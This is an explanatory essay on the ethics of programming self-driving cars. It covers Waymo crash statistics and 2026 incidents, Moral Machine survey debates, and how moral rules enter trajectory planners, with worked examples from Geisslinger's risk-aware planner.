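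Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it published the data so that others can check the results. The results depend partly on a correction for crashes that human drivers never report. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to about 74 percent, and the reduction in rear-end crashes from 48 to about 23 percent. The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, and does not adjust for the time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted people, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars do better than current traffic, but not that they do better than a careful driver. Analysts cited by Quartz also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

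Empty cars explain some of the drop in injury crashes, because fewer people can be hurt when a car has no passengers. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they open have fallen by a similar amount.

Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. At the national rate, we would expect three deaths in 271.3 million miles, but a fleet with exactly that death rate would still have none about one time in 20.

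We can't infer from these results how much weight Waymo's planner gives to a pedestrian's safety. A car that avoids drunk driving, distraction and speeding would injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, even if its planner gave passengers' safety twice as much weight as pedestrians' safety.

Injury counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Investigators had documented cars in Atlanta and Austin passing buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by November 17, 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen,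 2026) also reports the agency's doubts about the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. None of these incidents would add to the figures in the table, even though a child could have stepped out in front of any of the cars.

### Three crashes from 2026

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the crash in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of cars in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked, hit her with the front right of the car and stopped in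 its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The Waymo was empty, so there was no passenger whose safety had to be weighed against the girl's. The preliminary account shows that the car braked, but not whether it could have steered around her or whether its software evaluated that option. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The investigation is mainly about how the car was driving before the girl appeared.

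A small difference in speed could have prevented the collision. The car was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation uses the company's approximate speeds and assumes constant braking, so it cannot replace a reconstruction of the crash.

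The second crash looks more like a philosopher's example, and is close to Nyholm and Smids's case of the veering truck and the man on the pavement. Early on July 26, a car in the Pico-Union neighbourhood of Los Angeles hit a woman, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo with passengers inside. Waymo says the woman was pushing a cart across the street, according to ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).

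The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's report to NHTSA. After striking the pedestrian, the car crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left side of a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, one Waymo passenger reported a moderate injury, and another reported a minor one. The summary leaves out how the Waymo moved in the last seconds before the collision and whether anyone was on the pavement. The Waymo may have stayed in its lane to avoid hitting someone there, or it may have had no time to move.

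In the third crash, also in July, a Waymo in Miami Beach was moving slowly and giving way to a pedestrian. It stopped when another car began to pull out. That car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into the front of the stationary Waymo, according to the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Although the company wrote this account, it is detailed enough to suggest that the Waymo had no choice about whom to hit.

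Waymo's statistics classify a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions, so they would count both July crashes as causing serious injury, even though another car hit the pedestrian and the cyclist first. In a similar crash in Dallas in August, a man died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

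The companies' own logs probably contain more detailed evidence about these crashes. Waymo says its sensors give it much richer information about its crashes than public data provide about human drivers' crashes. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines what stops companies from sharing such data. If a car's planner scores several possible trajectories, its log could show which ones it considered, its estimate of how likely each was to hit someone, and why it chose one over the others. For the Santa Monica crash, investigators could then check whether the software had treated the queue of cars outside a school as a reason to slow down before the girl ran out.

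## Does public opinion settle how the car should be programmed?

Moral Machine users tended to save people of higher social status over those of lower status. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports an effect of 0.35, which means users saved the higher-status group about 67.5 percent of the time. Few people would want a government to order cars to do the same. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the experiment, has said the team included status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy (Hölzer, *Enter Technico*, 2025). When Bigman and Gray's respondents could choose equal treatment, only 12.7 percent preferred to save people of higher status.

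A better questionnaire can measure people's preferences more accurately, but it can't show that cars should follow them. The fact that most people want cars to save the larger group doesn't imply that cars should do so, unless we add a moral premise such as "cars should do what most people want". Bergmann and colleagues quote the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks scientific results can be important in a moral argument, but only together with a premise that science does not supply. People who want surveys to influence policy disagree about what that premise should be.

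### What the public will accept

One possible practical premise is that self-driving cars can save lives only if people accept them. Bergmann and colleagues argue that this acceptance may depend on whether people find the cars' behavior acceptable. The Moral Machine researchers similarly thought that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they were too far from what the public wanted, and that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of differences between countries.

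On this view, public preferences rule out some programs but don't determine which of the rest to use. If the public would tolerate five different rules, acceptance is no reason to prefer any one of them over the others. People may also tolerate more than researchers assume. Driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in California, and none of those passengers had to approve a crash rule first. If people would only use cars that unfairly favour their passengers, a government might allow those cars in order to save lives, but the rule would still be unfair.

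Bergmann and colleagues don't want public intuitions to decide alone. They favour "reflective equilibrium", a method John Rawls described, in which you compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less credible until the two agree. A society can do the same through public debate. To see how far Germany was from such agreement, they compared the choices people made in their simulator with the rules of a German government commission on self-driving cars. The choices were consistent with the commission's view that reducing the number of victims could be justified. But most participants sacrificed themselves to save groups, saved children over adults and drove onto the pavement when that saved more people, all of which conflicted with the commission's rules.

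They propose explaining the rules to the public and debating them, then reconsidering the rules if people's attitudes don't change much. This gives the public a lot of influence, since a prejudice that survived the debate would be a reason to reconsider the rule against it.

### When the majority wants something unlawful

Critics of the Moral Machine reply that human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and allows deadly force only in a few circumstances, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Article 14 forbids discrimination in how people enjoy that right. If governments followed their citizens' preferences, cars in one country might always hit the elderly person and cars in another might always hit the child. Each country would then give some people's lives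 less protection because of their age, no matter how many citizens approved.

The critics also appeal to tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them through carelessness. Suppose a manufacturer follows a survey and programs its cars to save the elderly, and one of the cars kills a child. If the parents sue, the court will ask whether the company took the care a reasonable person would have taken. The company might present survey answers from millions of ordinary people. But in 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that judges decide what a reasonable person would do by applying a legal standard, and that testimony from actual reasonable people is irrelevant. That case was about a public contract, so it is uncertain how courts would treat a programmed choice between victims.

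These arguments are strong against rules based on age, gender or status, but weaker against a rule of saving the larger group, which doesn't single out any category of people. The German commission, however, also objected to offsetting victims against one another. The arguments hardly apply to how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

The British philosopher John Harris rejected the whole Moral Machine project in 2020. He compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. He also cited an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The court did not accept necessity as a defence to murder, and Harris thought the Moral Machine was based on an undefended assumption that a car may kill innocent people when it has to.

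Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors were individuals in an emergency, whereas a rule for cars is a general policy that a society makes in advance. A democracy can change its laws as long as it respects constitutional rights, so a preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with current law. They also doubt that philosophers are better judges, and research has found that the order and wording of cases influence professional philosophers' moral judgments too. But that research concerns reactions to particular cases, and philosophers may still be better at noticing that two principles conflict. Other people can also check their arguments.

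Paulo and colleagues conclude that surveys should inform policy without deciding it. They would give weight to the majority's view, except when the majority turns against an identifiable minority. In their example, 70 percent of a population is elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. These voters are protecting themselves at other people's expense, so the size of the majority is no evidence that the rule is fair. The same problem could arise if a town where nearly everyone drives and few people walk voted on whether cars should protect their passengers.

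In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane turned this middle position into a method they call "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". As Hölzer describes it, researchers collect the public's preferences and remove those that reflect prejudice or a badly designed question. They then compare the rest with the moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of debate, and can also consider professional guidelines. The more people want a policy and the better it fits the theories, the more support it has.

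A rule favouring high-status people would probably fail at the first stage, while a rule favouring the larger group does fairly well at both. Cases are harder when public support and theoretical support conflict. If 60 percent of the public and one major theory favour one rule, while 40 percent and two theories favour another, the method doesn't specify how to weigh the larger public share against the additional theory.

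### Letting models of people vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) gave public preferences a much more direct role. Their system predicts how people would vote on a new dilemma and chooses the option it predicts would win. They intended it only for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle.

The system first needs people to compare pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine supplied about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, which show how many characters of each type there are, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

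Next, the software learns a set of weights for each person, written βᵢ for person i. It scores an outcome x by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight and adding up the results, which gives βᵢ · x. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model predicts only the probability that person i prefers x to another outcome z:

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as x's lead grows. The software finds the weights that make the person's answers most likely.

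A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the third step combines them in advance by taking the average of everyone's weights:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

In the last step, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with a single averaged model of this kind, that outcome wins under every voting rule that meets a few basic conditions, so designers don't have to choose among those rules.

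An invented example with three people shows how the average can differ from a vote. In it, the car can save either two pedestrians crossing illegally or one crossing legally.

| Person | Weight per life | Weight for crossing legally | Score for saving the two | Score for saving the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.67 |

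A and B would each save the two 84 percent of the time, and C would almost never do so. If all three voted, saving the two would get about 56 percent of the vote on average. But the averaged weights favour saving the one, because C's strong preference outweighs the milder preferences of A and B. Strength in the model is largely estimated from consistency, so someone who always answers the same way has more influence than someone whose answers vary.

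Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with an estimate of the full vote. The two produced the same winner in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten.

However, this test compares the average with the individual models, not with people's actual judgments. In a simulation with 20 features, models learned from 30 comparisons per person picked the right winner only 74.6 percent of the time. The Moral Machine has more features and fewer than half as many comparisons per person. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across a large population, but this would only happen with random errors, not ones that everyone shares. Every user who had to choose between men and women gave the software evidence about gender, even if they thought gender shouldn't count, so the averaged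 model can give it a weight that most people would reject.

### What the average hides

An average also doesn't show whether people broadly agree or belong to opposed groups. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed a population split into a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. They counted how often the averaged model's choice matches the minority's when the groups disagree.

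The minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree about more cases. Suppose the minority makes up 30 percent of the population. The model implies that it wins about 26 percent of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all possible cases, but only about 12.5 percent if they disagree about five-sixths of them.

People could also answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its preferences until the average matches what it wants. The minority can exaggerate in response, and sometimes the two sides never reach a stable position. But Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

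Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. If each dilemma went to a simple majority vote, the minority in this example would never win, so averaging honest answers is more generous to them. Taking the median of each weight would also let the majority win every time. A third alternative is to follow the preferences of one person picked at random. A 30 percent minority would then have a 30 percent chance of setting the rule, and nobody would gain by lying, but the person picked might hold views that almost everyone finds appalling.

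*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests a different approach, using a model of each country's preferences to cast its votes on a series of Moral Machine cases. It compares ordinary voting rules with rules designed to give groups a proportional say. A proportional say seems fair for some disagreements, such as how much public money to spend on parks. But if a third of voters want cars to save executives over homeless people, it doesn't follow that cars should do so in a third of crashes.

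Separate rules for each country would avoid averaging across cultures, but Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would then have to develop country-specific versions of their cars. France was in the cluster of countries whose Moral Machine users had an especially strong preference for sparing the young, while Germany was not. A car that followed local preferences might therefore give a child more priority after crossing from Germany into France.

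### Should the owner choose?

If people disagree, perhaps each owner should choose the rule for their own car. The philosopher Jason Millar raised this possibility in 2014 with the "tunnel problem", in which you are alone in a self-driving car on a narrow mountain road. As the car nears a tunnel, a child runs into the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

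Millar compares this to an end-of-life decision. Doctors normally may not make such a decision for a patient who is able to make it, and Millar doubts that engineers have the authority to make it for a passenger. In a reader poll about the case, 44 percent thought the passenger should decide, 33 percent preferred lawmakers and 12 percent preferred the designer or manufacturer. The readers chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

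The comparison with medicine supports letting passengers sacrifice themselves, but not letting them sacrifice the child. A patient who refuses treatment risks only their own life, while the passenger's choice also determines whether the child lives, and the child has no say in it.

In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" with settings ranging from favouring other people, through impartiality, to favouring the passengers. Users could act on their own moral views and would take on some responsibility for the result. In a driverless taxi, though, it is unclear who should choose the setting, since strangers sharing a ride may disagree and the car may have no passengers at all.

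Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year that the state should impose a single setting. If owners could choose, self-protective settings would spread and leave everyone in more danger, as in the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described. Because no owner can prevent this alone, Gogoll and Müller think people have a self-interested reason to accept a compulsory rule. Bergmann and colleagues also favour a uniform procedure, and worry that manufacturers might otherwise sell more self-protective software to wealthier customers.

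Opponents reply that a compulsory setting forces some people to use a car that acts against their conscience. They also think liability law could discourage selfish settings if courts could make owners pay for harm caused by an unreasonable setting. But this works only if owners expect to be held liable, and someone who believes a selfish setting will save their life may accept the risk of a lawsuit. Letting owners choose within limits would be a compromise, though the state would still have to set the limits.

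### A case for public choice and an engineer's reply

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save. They develop the argument partly through two fictional professors: Principia, who trusts law and moral principle and is suspicious of surveys, and Skeptico, who thinks surveys have value if researchers interpret them carefully. They adopt the method of Savulescu and colleagues but add human rights as a tie-breaker when results are unclear.

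Paulo and Kirchmair's main example is age. Survey results on age conflict, and so do moral theories. A utilitarian may favour young people because they have more years ahead of them, whereas Kant's ethics forbids choosing by personal features. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the human right to equality, which they interpret as ruling out the use of age.

Hölzer welcomes the tie-breaker but questions how much it adds. Kantian ethics and human rights may forbid discrimination for the same moral reason, in which case the method counts that reason twice. Such a tie-breaker can also exclude a rule without showing which remaining rule is best. Rights also need interpretation. Bergmann and colleagues point out that Germany's constitution does not list age among its forbidden grounds of discrimination.

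Hölzer's main complaint is that the book has a philosopher and a survey enthusiast but no engineer, so *Enter Technico* adds one called Technico. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral student and says the views are personal. Carmakers have an interest in simple rules they can follow and defend, which is a reason to judge the technical arguments on their merits.

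Technico's first concern is uncertainty. The book largely sets probabilities aside when it defends trolley cases as a way to isolate moral questions. It then tells regulators that probabilities matter, but doesn't explain how to weigh a likely injury against an unlikely death. In one of its examples, the "Microcar", an empty car with failed brakes can be stopped by steering a small occupied car into its path, killing one passenger to save five pedestrians. The book rejects this but allows a car to swerve to save a larger group. Hölzer notes that philosophers still have no widely accepted explanation for that difference, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually changed her mind about whether a bystander may divert the trolley.

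Hölzer wants braking to be the default in a crash. Swerving can take the car towards people its sensors have missed, and a car that leaves the road may have poor grip or roll over. Hölzer also thinks braking best satisfies the book's recommendations to reduce risk, respect traffic rules and limit active interference.

That depends on how large the hidden dangers are. In the earlier example with the pedestrian and the cyclist, braking led to 0.41 expected deaths and swerving right to 0.28. Swerving would therefore be safer unless dangers the software couldn't detect added more than 0.13 expected deaths. Braking is a sensible default while engineers can't estimate these dangers well, but better estimates could justify exceptions.

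The two sides also disagree about the result of one study. Paulo and Kirchmair consider the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their most important finding. They report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 percent still wanted to save more lives when equal treatment was an option, and 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer believes they have reversed these two figures. Paulo and Kirchmair's reading fits the other results better. In the first study, 39.7 percent chose equal treatment on this question, and support for that option fell on several other questions after the rewording in the second study. Their reading shows a similar fall on this question, whereas Hölzer's would mean that support more than doubled.

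Technico also shows that a rule to treat people equally isn't enough to make a car treat them equally. According to Hölzer, a car that can't reliably recognise age or gender may still treat groups differently. Children are harder to detect because they are smaller, and software may be worse at recognising people who rarely appear in its training data. To find and reduce such errors, engineers may need to label the features that the car must ignore when choosing whom to hit.

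Suppose a car detects adults 40 metres away but small children only at 30. Even if its rule for crashes ignores age, the car has ten metres less in which to brake for a child. Better sensors and training could narrow this gap but might not close it, so Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. None of the surveys described here included that question.

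## How is a moral rule written into driving software?

Engineers have to express a moral rule in a form that the planner can apply, several times a second, to every trajectory it considers. The three main techniques are to forbid certain trajectories, to rank the rules so that a more important one always takes priority, and to give each consideration a weight and add up the results. The choice of technique can change how the car drives, even when the moral aim stays the same.

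### Forbidding, ranking and weighing

In the earlier example, where a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line, the car can wait for the van to leave, creep past it or pass at normal speed. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| Movement | Added risk (millionths) | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | no | 120 seconds |
| Creep past | 1 | yes | 10 seconds |
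| Pass at normal speed | 4 | yes | none |

A hard constraint is a condition that every trajectory has to meet. If "never cross a solid line" is a hard constraint, the software discards both ways of passing and the car waits, even if the van has broken down. Hard constraints are easy to understand and to check, since a single crossing proves that the car broke the rule. But sometimes no trajectory meets every constraint, for example when another vehicle veers into the car's lane. The software then needs a fallback, and choosing one is another moral decision.

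*Ethics of automated vehicles* discusses letting self-driving cars break traffic rules for safety, for example by speeding or mounting the pavement. It argues that current traffic rules don't suit these cars and that writing new rules only for them would be inappropriate. It suggests instead using "ethical goal functions", formulas that describe what the car should achieve. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, see a similar problem in everyday driving. They think most current planners rely on rigid rules, which work badly when legality conflicts with comfort, as it can at an empty intersection. They propose judging each trajectory by how well it responds to the reasons of the people involved.

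Ranking the rules avoids some of this rigidity. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a format called a rulebook, which the self-driving car company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. As *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains, one rule can outrank another, two rules can be equally important, or two rules can be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. For example, keeping clear of pedestrians might outrank the speed limit, while the speed limit and staying in the lane might be incomparable. If one trajectory breaks only the speed limit and another only leaves the lane, the rulebook doesn't determine which is better. Engineers can add more rankings later, and they can adapt an international rulebook by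 adding local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

When every rule has its own rank, the planner can compare trajectories in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. It compares them on the most important rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie. If risk ranks first in the van example, the car waits, because creeping past adds one millionth of risk and no delay is long enough to outweigh that. To keep the car moving, designers can add a tolerance, for example by treating all risks below two millionths as equal. Waiting and creeping past would then tie on risk. The car would wait if the solid line ranked next, and creep past if delay did.

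With weighted costs, any consideration can be traded against any other. Suppose the software adds 5 points for each millionth of risk, 20 for crossing the line and 1 for each second of delay, and chooses the option with the lowest total. Waiting adds up to 120 points, creeping past to 35 and passing at normal speed to 40, so the car creeps past. If the van were leaving in 25 seconds, the car would wait. But if the designer lowered the weight on risk from 5 points to 2, passing at normal speed would total 28 points and creeping past 32, so the car would take the riskier option. Few people who saw the 2 in the code would realise it had this effect.

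The techniques overlap. If each millionth of risk carried a penalty of more than 90 points, the weighted planner would wait the full two minutes, like the planner that ranks risk first. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) presents a method for converting a fully ranked rulebook into a single formula with adjustable parameters, which software can optimise.

The techniques also don't correspond neatly to moral theories. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites a 2017 paper by Thornton and colleagues on vehicle control as an example of deontology, and a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues as an example of consequentialism. Wang and colleagues used lexicographic optimisation, which ranks objectives in strict order of priority. Engineers can use such an order to rank outcomes, for example by putting deaths before injuries, even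 though strict priorities may seem a more natural fit for duties.

### From trajectories to risks

At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger and colleagues developed a planner that combines all three techniques. They released its code and described the planner in a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives more detail.

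The planner starts with a reference path along the road. It combines several sideways shifts from this path with several target speeds to produce a set of smooth trajectories, each two seconds long. It repeats this process every tenth of a second.

For each trajectory, the planner then estimates the risk to every road user it has detected. A neural network predicts where each of them will be at each moment, as a probability distribution that falls off with distance from the most likely position. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of this distribution that lies within the space the car plans to occupy. This estimate accounts for uncertainty about how road users will move, but not for the possibility that the car has failed to detect someone or has misjudged its own position.

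The planner measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the estimated probability that a collision would cause at least a serious injury. This depends largely on how abruptly a person's speed changes. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,600 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A second formula converts this change into harm:

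H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body around them. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. The cyclist's estimated harm is higher because the cyclist undergoes a larger change in speed and lacks protection. A planner that uses these estimates will tend to protect cyclists even without a separate instruction.

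The researchers made moral choices in this part of the software too. They left out age, gender and damage to property. They also corrected a bias in the crash data. Cars nearly always have someone in the driver's seat but often have nobody next to them, so the data made a collision on the driver's side look worse than one on the passenger's side. Without this correction, the planner would have been biased toward hitting the passenger's side, even when someone was sitting there.

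The planner calculates each road user's risk at every moment of a trajectory and uses the highest value over the two seconds. It doesn't add the values together, because successive values mostly refer to the same possible collision.

### A limit on risk

The planner next sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest contains those the car physically can't follow, the second those predicted to end in a collision, the third those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest those that pass every test. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories, so the car may exceed the risk limit only when no trajectory passes every test.

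The planner considers comfort and progress only while the car has an acceptably safe option, as in the five-step model by Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge. Otherwise it considers only risk. Safety therefore has absolute priority in dangerous situations but not in ordinary driving.

Geisslinger tested the limit in a simulation of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook. The planner penalized driving below the target speed, so the more the car slowed down, the more risk the planner accepted. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking. This result depended on planning two seconds ahead. With a one-second horizon, the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking before the car began to overtake.

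Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend a particular limit. They suggest the risk of human driving as a first reference point, but expect people to accept self-driving cars only if the cars are considerably safer than human drivers. They want society to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

### Four principles in one formula

The planner uses four principles to calculate a risk cost for each remaining trajectory. In the table, Rᵢ is the risk to road user i, Hᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of road users.

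| Principle | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n | High average risk |
| Equality | J_E = Σ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / number of pairs | Differences in risk between road users |
| Maximin | J_M = (highest Hᵢ)^γ | The most severe possible injury |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σ rᵢ · Rᵢ | Nothing; it reduces the weight of risk to those who caused the danger |

Geisslinger and colleagues apply maximin only to how bad a collision would be, however unlikely it is, whereas Leben applies it to people's chances of survival.

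Geisslinger gives an example for each of the first three principles to show why none is enough by itself. Minimising total risk would mean giving one person a 50 percent chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0, and the other no risk, rather than giving both a 50 percent chance of harm of 0.6. Equality would mean accepting certain harm of 1.0 to both people rather than a 10 percent chance of very slight harm to one, because only one person would bear that risk. Maximin would mean accepting certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other rather than a 50 percent chance of harm of 1.0 to each.

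To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking the laws of physics or traffic. If a cyclist could be hit only outside that area, for example after running a red light, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for the collision. It then assigns the cyclist a value r between 0 and 1, but never exactly 1, since that would remove the cyclist's risk from the total. Motor vehicles also always receive a small r because their mass endangers others. A driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is responsible for that collision. The researchers leave the exact values open.

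The thesis combines the four principles as follows, with a weight w for each of the first three:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

The preprint of the original paper has a mistake in this formula. The last term repeats J_B, but according to the text it should be responsibility. As printed, the first and last terms cancel, so the planner would ignore total risk.

The division by n in the last term, which the preprint also lacks, matters too. Suppose there are two road users, and one has an r of 0.6. That person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the average. If the formula subtracted the full 0.6, the weight would be −0.1, and this part of the formula would reward the car for endangering them. Dividing by two means only 0.3 is subtracted, which leaves a weight of 0.2. Geisslinger warns about this danger in the thesis and added the division to prevent the planner from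 punishing people.

The average also counts road users rather than people. The software has no data on how many people are in a vehicle, so a full bus counts the same as a single cyclist. Hölzer notes that current systems can't always determine how many people are involved in a situation. This planner therefore reflects the preference for saving more lives, the most consistent finding in the surveys, only when the people are separate road users, such as a group of pedestrians.

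### What one exponent can change

Risks are usually tiny because collisions are unlikely, but the maximin term leaves out probability, so it can be hundreds of times larger than the other terms. Geisslinger chose a value for the exponent γ in the maximin formula that brings the term's average into a range similar to theirs.

The table shows an invented example with a car and a cyclist. Each score is the sum of the average risk, the inequality and the maximin term, all with a weight of 1, and the planner picks the option with the lowest score.

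| Trajectory | Risk to car, cyclist | Worst harm | Average risk | Inequality | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002, 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.008 | 0.5140 | 0.0150 |
| B | 0.005, 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.0055 | 0.001 | 0.4065 | 0.0066 |
| C | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.5035 | 0.0045 |

With an exponent of 1, the maximin terms are 0.5 and 0.4, much larger than the other terms. With an exponent of 10, they fall to about 0.001 and 0.0001. The planner picks B over A at either exponent because B is better by every measure. Compared with B, C halves the cyclist's risk and more than halves the car's, but a collision would be worse. The planner picks B when the exponent is 1 and C when it is 10, switching at about 8.1. An engineer who adjusts the exponent to balance the terms therefore also decides whether the cyclist faces a risk of 0.006 or 0.003.

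With an exponent of 10, the maximin principle has little effect on how the planner treats moderately severe collisions, but it makes the planner avoid very severe ones almost regardless of how unlikely they are. If the worst harms were 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, the maximin terms would be about 0.35 and 0.11, and the difference between them would be far larger than any risk in the table. Lowering the weight w_M would instead reduce the principle's influence equally for both kinds of collision.

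The example also shows how two principles can conflict. Suppose the cyclist has run a red light and has an r of 0.5. After the reduction for responsibility, the average risk is 0.0035 for A and 0.0040 for B, so A is now better on that measure. But the equality term still counts the full gap between the car's risk and the cyclist's. With an exponent of 10, B still beats A, with a score of 0.0051 against 0.0125. If the designers wanted the cyclist's responsibility to matter here, they would also have to lower the weight of equality.

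### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems for simulators. Some come from recorded traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared the "ethical" planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

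The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility principle. It makes little sense to hold other road users responsible for a collision when only the car can brake or swerve to avoid it.

The researchers compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

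The thesis repeats the test with weights from an online survey. Each of the survey's nine questions offered two ways of dividing danger between two people. In one example, the first option gave one person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have the same total risk, but the first has the lower worst harm and the second is more equal, so the answer shows whether the respondent cares more about limiting the worst harm or about equality.

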